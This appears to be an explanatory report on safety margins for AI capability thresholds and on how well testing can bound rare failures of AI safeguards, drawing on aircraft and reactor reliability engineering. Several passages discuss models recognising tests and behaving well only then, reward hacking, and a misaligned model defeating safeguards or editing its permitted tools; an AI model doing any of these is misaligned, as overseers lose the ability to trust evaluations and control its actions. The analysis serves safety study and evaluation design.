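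### Margins in the rules

Anthropic wrote buffers of this kind into its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It measured them in effective compute, which is the computing used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The company committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It also intended its warning tests to trigger early enough that a model would not become dangerous between tests.

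The 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time trigger to six months. In the hypothetical example, six months of progress would use up 18 of the 20 points.

Compute is a convenient measure for a buffer because a developer can calculate it before training ends, but it is only a proxy for capability. A fourfold increase in compute might add little hacking skill or a great deal. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that government rules largely assumed that capability comes from larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers. Anthropic's time trigger covered some of this progress, but only when tests took place.

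Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from 2026, puts more weight on periodic risk reports, in which the company sets out its evidence and judges how much risk its models pose. The allowance for error becomes part of that judgement. This lets Anthropic consider evidence that a margin set as a multiple of compute leaves out, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the company has used up its margin.

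The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has the most explicit wording on safety margins. Developers can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign it must decide in advance what level of each systemic risk they will accept, and must include a safety margin when they judge whether a model stays within that level. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that people might circumvent or switch off.

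The first two allowances correspond to the monthly progress and the elicitation gap in the invented case. The allowance for safeguards extends the margin to models that have already crossed a capability threshold and depend on layers of safeguards. The Code sets no number for any of these allowances, so a company could sign it and keep a small margin, as long as it could justify calling the margin appropriate. Still, the wording gives a regulator grounds to ask how large the company thinks its errors are, which a threshold alone does not.

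### Acting on a threshold before confirming it

OpenAI faced the problem in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, the level below.

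On 7 August, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later with limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

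"Cannot rule out" is a margin rule because the developer must act when the top of the uncertainty range reaches the threshold, which is when M/U falls to 1. Waiting for confirmation would have left Astra under the old controls for another 25 days.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. The reasons for these delays were the rule and the July intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

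The rule also gave no warning before August. OpenAI had placed the previous model in the High category, but a category does not show how close a model is to the next one up. Astra already existed when the testers began, so it may have had the dangerous ability for some time under weaker controls. A margin that a company checks only when it evaluates a finished model gives no protection during training.

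Astra's margin would still be hard to quantify because the result depends on the test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a second version from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws in the process. The security company Irregular tested both models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the following success rates.

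| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The top row shows Astra far ahead of its predecessor, while the bottom row shows no difference between them. Both models also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so a developer could not use the difficulty labels as a scale for setting a threshold and measuring how far below it a model falls. OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as benchmarks. In the assessments, Astra discovered new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. That evidence matches the wording of the threshold better than any percentage does, but it shows only that a model has crossed the threshold and doesn't measure how far another model is from it.

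### Perplexity as a common scale

A safety margin needs a scale on which distances are meaningful. Test scores make a poor scale because a model that scores 98% has almost no room left to show improvement. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

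On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models on a different scale, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each point in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next word fragments. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, so better predictions mean lower loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, which is as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

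GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

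OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

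Loss has advantages for this purpose because it changes by small amounts and does not depend on how skilfully testers elicit a model's abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute, because efficiency gains account for so much recent progress.

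But a margin also requires a threshold, and nobody knows where dangerous abilities lie on this scale. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI learned what a model at 0.76 could do by building one. The distances on the scale are also small. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, and the step from 0.76 to the start of Pachocki's next window is 0.06. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the evaluation used little data.

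Kaplan's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), included Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. His main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5.

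OpenAI's curve supports Kaplan. Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable. A developer that relied on loss alone would have thought throughout that its safety margin was almost intact.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. One possible reason is reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing what its trainers intended. OpenAI lists it among the behaviours it worries about in its account of its August pause.

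Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave untouched. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. In the invented case, the score would rise by about 1.6 points a month, and the spare margin would last two months instead of one. Ivanov is unsure that the result transfers. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else, so the true benefit may be smaller.

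A practical obstacle is that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so a score of 0.76 at one company has no definite equivalent at the other. Measuring loss on a shared body of text would solve part of this, if the companies could keep that text out of their training data. Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The Rupture Brief could not find this idea in either OpenAI essay.

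Loss would work best as an early warning. If it falls sharply during pretraining, then even before reinforcement learning adds to the model's abilities, the developer knows that the finished model may be much stronger than the last one. The developer could tighten its controls at that point, and use tests of the dangerous ability to measure the margin itself. Pachocki's proposal allows this, because it bases the limits on other measurements as well as loss.

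### Eight months of cyber ranges

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute show how quickly a margin on such tests can disappear. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. By December, models were solving a much harder range every time.

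| Range | Network | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended; 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10; later version of Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended; no earlier model had solved it | Later version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security, with no deliberately planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol, none; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

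The results for the two versions of Mythos Preview suggest that the uncertainty term should allow for changes between versions of a model. Ten attempts are few, so luck could explain a good part of the rise from 3 to 6. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, and the AI Security Institute concluded that new versions of an existing model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the best models can do. A developer who tests one version and releases a later one under the same name could miss such a change. The Decoder reported at the time that the newest models were too capable for the institute's tests and so far off earlier trends that forecasts had become unreliable.

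Zero Energy was meant to restore some room at the top of the scale. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the test and expected it to remain unsolved for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not describe the public version. None of this explains the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt.

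Sol's score of zero did not establish that there was plenty of margin, though a tester could have read it that way before Astra. The test counts only complete successes, so a model that fails at the last step scores the same zero as one that fails at the first. After Astra, the scores are all at the top, and testers can no longer use the range to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The range could have measured a distance only for models that scored in between, and none of the three did. For The Last Ones, the institute also recorded how many of the 32 steps each model completed, which gives a much better idea of how close a failing model came. Counting steps is harder for a network with no planned route through it.

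The hypothetical developer assumed steady progress of 3 points a month, but real progress can come in a single jump with a new model. Astra scored 49 points more than its predecessor on Irregular's Easy challenges, and on Zero Energy the score rose from the lowest possible to the highest. A 20-point margin would have covered neither jump. Developers would do better to base their margins on the largest jump they have seen between successive models, or to test each model several times during training so that the jumps between tests are smaller.

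## How much testing can prove about rare failures

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer depends on safeguards and needs to know how often they miss harmful requests. The direct way to measure this is to send harmful requests and count the misses. A developer who sees 50 misses in 5,000 requests can estimate the miss probability at about 1%. When misses are rare, the count is usually zero, and the developer has to work out how high the miss probability could still be.

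### The rule of three

Let p be the miss probability, and suppose a developer runs n independent tests with the same mix of demands as real use. The chance that the safeguard stops all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

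| Miss probability to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

A safeguard that meets the standard can still fail the test. If its true miss probability is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a miss. To have a 50% chance of passing, it needs a miss probability less than a quarter of the standard's limit.

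The tests also have to be independent. A million rewordings of fifty harmful requests may carry little more information than fifty tests.

Testing each layer separately takes far fewer tests, but the developer has to assume that the layers fail independently. Showing that two layers each miss at most one demand in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests per layer without a failure, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. The independence assumption replaces nearly three million tests, and checking it takes a very long test.

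### Aircraft software and the billion-hour problem

Engineers met this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester running one copy of it would wait about ten billion hours, on average, to see a single failure.

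| Copies on test | Expected wait |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures and repairs to predict how reliable a program has become. Butler and Finelli fitted one to six programs and extended the trend to the required reliability. Even if the trend held, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testers find and remove large faults early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

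Testers also cannot establish by experiment that failures are independent. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 in ten billion per hour for a system of three voting versions, when the true rate is several hundred times higher. Similarly, two AI classifiers' failures may not be independent even if the classifiers have never missed the same test prompt.

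AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a classifier in parallel and need not wait for demands to arrive in real time. Butler and Finelli noted that if a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, it needs only 1.3 years of testing to reach the aircraft standard. A large company can afford to run three million automated prompts.

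Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once computers can simulate very long tests, confidence depends more on whether the test equipment and the judging of results can be trusted. For AI, a person or another model has to judge whether each answer was harmful. If the judge misses a random tenth of harmful answers, the bound on the failure rate rises only from 3/n to 3.3/n. But if it always misses one kind of harmful answer, no number of tests will reveal that kind. A judge built from the same underlying model as the classifier could easily miss the same kinds of harmful answer.

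### Even odds of another clean run

The rule of three limits p but doesn't give the chance that a safeguard will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that chance for an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and assumes that its failure rate is constant. After a period t₀ without failure, the probability of a further period t without failure is

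t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion hours without a failure require a billion such hours first. If the same formula applies to demands, a safeguard that has handled 10,000 test demands without a failure has about a 1% chance of handling the next million without one.

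An observer can do better only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify one, such as a good development method. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last eight models were all safe could claim a 90% chance that the ninth will be safe, assuming it resembles the others.

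Engineers gain confidence in a bridge by loading it more heavily than traffic ever will. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that this works only if engineers can identify the relevant stress and the structure responds to it smoothly. Software usually meets neither condition, and its failures come from particular combinations of events. A classifier that blocks a thousand crude requests a minute may still miss a single clever one when traffic is low.

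How low a failure rate anyone can prove depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests. Other writers often say the pair set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but the pair denied this in their 2011 article.

### Adding an expert's confidence

If tests alone are too weak, an assessor can combine them with expert opinion, but experts can rarely describe their beliefs in full. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask the expert for a single statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the miss probability is below 1 in 2,000." They then assume the worst set of beliefs that fits it, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference.

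Before any tests, the worst case puts 99% of the belief at exactly 1 in 2,000 and the other 1% at certain failure. The expected miss probability is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

or about 1 in 95. Nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1% of doubt.

A single passed test rules out the worst case, in which the safeguard always fails. After each run of tests, the method assigns the doubt to whichever failure rate now gives the most pessimistic result, then recalculates.

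| Clean tests | Expert 90% confident in 1 in 2,000 | Expert 99% confident in 1 in 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 236 | 1 in 1,170 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,120 | 1 in 1,860 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,860 | 1 in 1,980 |

The result never gets better than 1 in 2,000, however many tests follow, because the method does not count any belief that the system is better than that. The expert can lift this limit by adding a second, stronger claim with its own confidence level, and the result then approaches that claim as clean tests accumulate. But experts are poor at judging the extremes of a probability distribution, and Bishop and colleagues think they would be more comfortable estimating the chance that the system has no faults. If the expert is 50% confident that the system has no faults, and still 99% confident in the original claim, the result after a thousand clean tests is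 about 1 in 5,300. With 90% confidence that it has no faults, the result is about 1 in 31,000.

These figures are for one randomly chosen demand. Bishop and colleagues warn against using them to calculate the chance of surviving many demands, because a different set of beliefs gives the worst case for that calculation. Salako and Muhammad have since worked out the worst case for future failure-free operation in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

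The method is conservative about everything except the expert's stated opinion. Without that opinion, a thousand tests without a miss rule out only miss probabilities above 1 in 333, by the rule of three, so much of the stronger claim comes from the expert. For a reactor's protection software, the expert can draw on decades of experience with similar products, but an AI classifier may be a few months old and face attacks that didn't exist when its developer trained it. It is hard to see what would justify 99% confidence that the classifier's miss probability is at most 1 in 2,000, and even harder to justify 50% confidence that it never misses.

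### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

Some components are simple enough that they could plausibly be perfect. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary is hard-wired and does much less. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses this arrangement to avoid the problem of correlated failures.

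The complex channel is A and the simple one is B. The probability that A fails on a demand is p_A, and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand.

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would have stopped the demand.
2. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. If p_A and p_B are known, that fact says nothing about whether A fails on this particular demand.

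The probability of system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B. The failure probabilities of two ordinary layers can't be multiplied in this way, because a demand that is hard for one may be hard for the other. The bound holds here because the pessimistic assumption in step 2 already allows for that.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a doubt about one can spread to the other. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that some shared flaw defeats both channels:

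C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They consider 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B plausible for a well-designed system. Together these give a system failure probability of about 2 in 100,000. About 3,000 failure-free tests would support the figure for A, whereas testing the whole system to the same level would take about 150,000. The figure for B has to come mainly from analysis, such as a formal proof that the design meets its safety requirements. If B fails even once in testing, it is not perfect and the engineers must replace it. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach to systems whose second channel is only "quasi-perfect".

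Most AI safeguards could never be channel B, because refusal training, classifiers and AI monitors are large neural networks, and nobody can inspect one and conclude that it will never fail. Better candidates are a physical break in a network connection, a short list of permitted tools enforced by ordinary code, a hard cap on spending or data transfer, and a rule that a machine will not act without a key held by a person. An emergency stop might also qualify once someone has decided to press it, but that decision usually depends on a monitor.

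Even these are less simple in practice than on paper. OpenAI's isolation for models under test failed in July 2026, and a configuration error in September gave a research model internet access. Isolating a model with a software sandbox involves far more code than unplugging a cable. Channel B must also stop every demand in question, but no short rule can tell whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous. The two-channel argument therefore works much better for harmful actions than for harmful answers.

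B also needs to be able to act on its own. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, though there was fuel elsewhere on board. An independent fuel-level monitor could generate a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. An AI company that lets a complex monitor overrule a simple block would likewise avoid some false alarms, but would risk overruling the block when it was right.

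A capable, misaligned model belongs in C because it could defeat both channels. A model that can edit the list of permitted tools can also change whether B is perfect, which the argument treats as fixed.

### Forecasting from the worst answers in a sample

The methods so far count each test as a pass or a failure. Tests of a language model can give more information, because its output is sampled at random, and a request that it refuses today has some chance of getting a harmful answer on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the elicitation probability. Estimating it for each request shows how close each passed test was to failure.

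The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among a large number of future requests.

1. Collect a sample of requests of the kind the model will meet, perhaps 1,000.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one, either by drawing many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the values near zero.
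4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line, extend it to a share of 1 in 100,000, say, and convert the score there back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many kinds of distribution. In an invented example, the worst request in 100 gets a harmful answer once in 100,000 (10⁵) tries, and the worst in 1,000 gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 (10³) tries. The exponent falls from 5 to 3, which means it is multiplied by 0.6. If the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by 0.6 again, giving 1.8 and then 1.08. The forecast is therefore that the worst request in 10,000 gets a harmful answer in 1.6% of tries, and the worst in 100,000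 in 8%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make ten chemical and nine biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast results for much larger sets, then compared the forecasts with measured values. The alternative in the table fits a bell curve to the scores of the whole sample instead of concentrating on the top ten. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

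| Forecast | Average error, top ten scores | Average error, whole sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the alternative. How often forecasts are too low matters more for safety than the average error, because a low forecast could lead a developer to release a model too early.

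Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers drew whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a telltale word appeared anywhere. The average error fell to 0.17. They also forecast the highest probability, across various instructions, that a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the sample had made the bad option more likely than not.

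Even when each request is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer, a large number of requests can make at least one harmful answer likely. If a million independent requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The method can estimate rarer failures than the rule of three can because it assumes that the line stays straight. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample can change its slope. Jones and colleagues checked the method only on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample, while deployed models answer billions of requests a day. They expect it to work for larger sets too, but checking this would take the very large tests that the method is meant to replace.

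### Probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center tried to estimate very small probabilities by using the inner workings of a model. They chose an artificial problem whose answers they could check. They gave small models random text from a precisely defined source and asked how often a model would output one particular word fragment. They used about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method then had to estimate them with only 65,536 runs of the model.

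Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered source that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for this. If an input is a thousand times more likely under the altered source than under the original, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The researchers chose which inputs to favour using the model's gradients, which show how changing the input would affect the output.

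Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a model will produce a rare output without finding an input that causes it. The best version records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many of those would produce the output.

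Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling fails when no search can find an input that triggers the failure, as could happen with a well-hidden fault. Activation extrapolation can still give an estimate in that case, but it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which is as risky inside a model as it is between layers of defence.

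*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026), a follow-up, dealt with both weaknesses. Parulekar and Liu point out that the search methods often find nothing and report a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer with a real safety problem wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that can handle zeros and penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

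Their own estimator calculates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of less rare ones. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes slightly varied copies of them, and repeats. If one state in ten survives each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. This avoids the independence assumption but relies on a fitted model of which internal states are normal.

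With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new estimator beat the older activation method on two of three models and nearly tied with it on the third. With a heavier penalty for underestimates, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method despite its larger bias.

All this work is on models with one to four layers and on individual word fragments, whereas a harmful plan unfolds over thousands of fragments and many actions. The techniques are far from ready to certify a frontier model.

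### Tests that do not resemble use

Every estimate above assumes that the mix of demands in testing matches the mix in real use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability result from one environment to another. For AI safeguards, the environment includes people who are trying to change the mix of demands.

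Suppose a trick always gets past a safeguard but makes up only one in ten million test requests. A developer who runs three million tests has a 74% chance of never encountering it, and in that case will report a miss probability below one in a million. If the trick then spreads online until it makes up 1% of harmful requests, the safeguard will miss at least 1% of them, 10,000 times the reported bound, even though its code hasn't changed.

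Red-teamers look for such tricks directly, but they don't sample at random, so the rule of three doesn't apply to their results. Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

### Systems that change after the test

A test result applies only to the version tested. When testers find a miss, the developer will normally retrain the classifier, and the count of clean tests should then start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini were strict about this because a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. They thought the only way to gain high confidence in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

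AI developers change their systems far more often than aircraft makers do. They update models, rewrite instructions and connect new tools, and each change could open a gap in the system's protection. Developers can easily rerun automated tests, but repeating the same prompts proves less each time if they have trained the safeguard on them. A developer can carry over some confidence from the previous version, as conservative Bayesian inference allows, but has to argue that the change was small in the respects that matter, which is difficult to show for a neural network.

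### Models that recognise a test

Unlike aircraft software, a language model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Wu and Hilton describe the worst case, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in real use and behaves well only in training. Three million tests without a failure would show only how such a model behaves in tests.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort test transcripts from real ones. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for people. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes said it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved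 more often in some of the tests. Models have become much more capable since, so they are probably no worse at spotting tests.

A model that recognises a test may behave better simply because the scenario looks artificial, without intending to deceive. Whatever the reason, the tests no longer sample how the model behaves in real use, which weakens any statistical conclusion drawn from them. This affects refusal training and alignment most, because these safeguards depend on the model's own behaviour. A list of permitted tools, by contrast, works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test.

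Wu and Hilton suggest drawing test inputs from a distribution broad enough to give anything the model could meet in use at least a tiny probability, and estimating the chance of a catastrophic act across that distribution. This would require far better estimators than anyone has. A more practical option is to keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and forecasting how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. Real traffic contains the requests people send in practice, and a model is less likely to mistake it for a test. But the public is exposed by then, and the developer is relying on the safeguards while still learning how good they are.

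## What happened to layers and estimates in older industries

The builders of reactors, airliners and critical software couldn't test for very rare failures any better than AI developers can, but these systems have now been in use for decades. Their records help show whether layers failed as independently as engineers assumed and whether accidents were as rare as they predicted.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

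The clearest evidence on independence comes from software. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Before joining the experiment, each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

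Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. It happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

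Some students had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Having the same teachers doesn't explain this, because in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved versions from both universities. Versions also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are hard for everyone.

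Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version software, blamed the result on the students' casual methods, the small problem and inadequate testing. He and a colleague cited their own study of six programs. Their team had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They also objected that the UCLA specification had dictated so much of the design that the six programs were practically the same.

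A NASA-led team ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The team's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains why redundancy that works for hardware doesn't carry over easily to software. Physical parts often wear out at different times, but a design fault is present from the start. In an extreme example from 1996, the guidance computer on the European rocket Ariane 5 and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because a number was too large for them to handle.

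Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, but they claimed only that it did not hold for their problem. Their data show a large benefit from using multiple versions, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated how often a majority vote among three of the versions would fail.

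| System | Average failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| One version | 1 in 1,400 |
| Three versions voting, as observed | 1 in 27,000 |
| Three versions voting, if failures were independent | about 1 in 930,000 |

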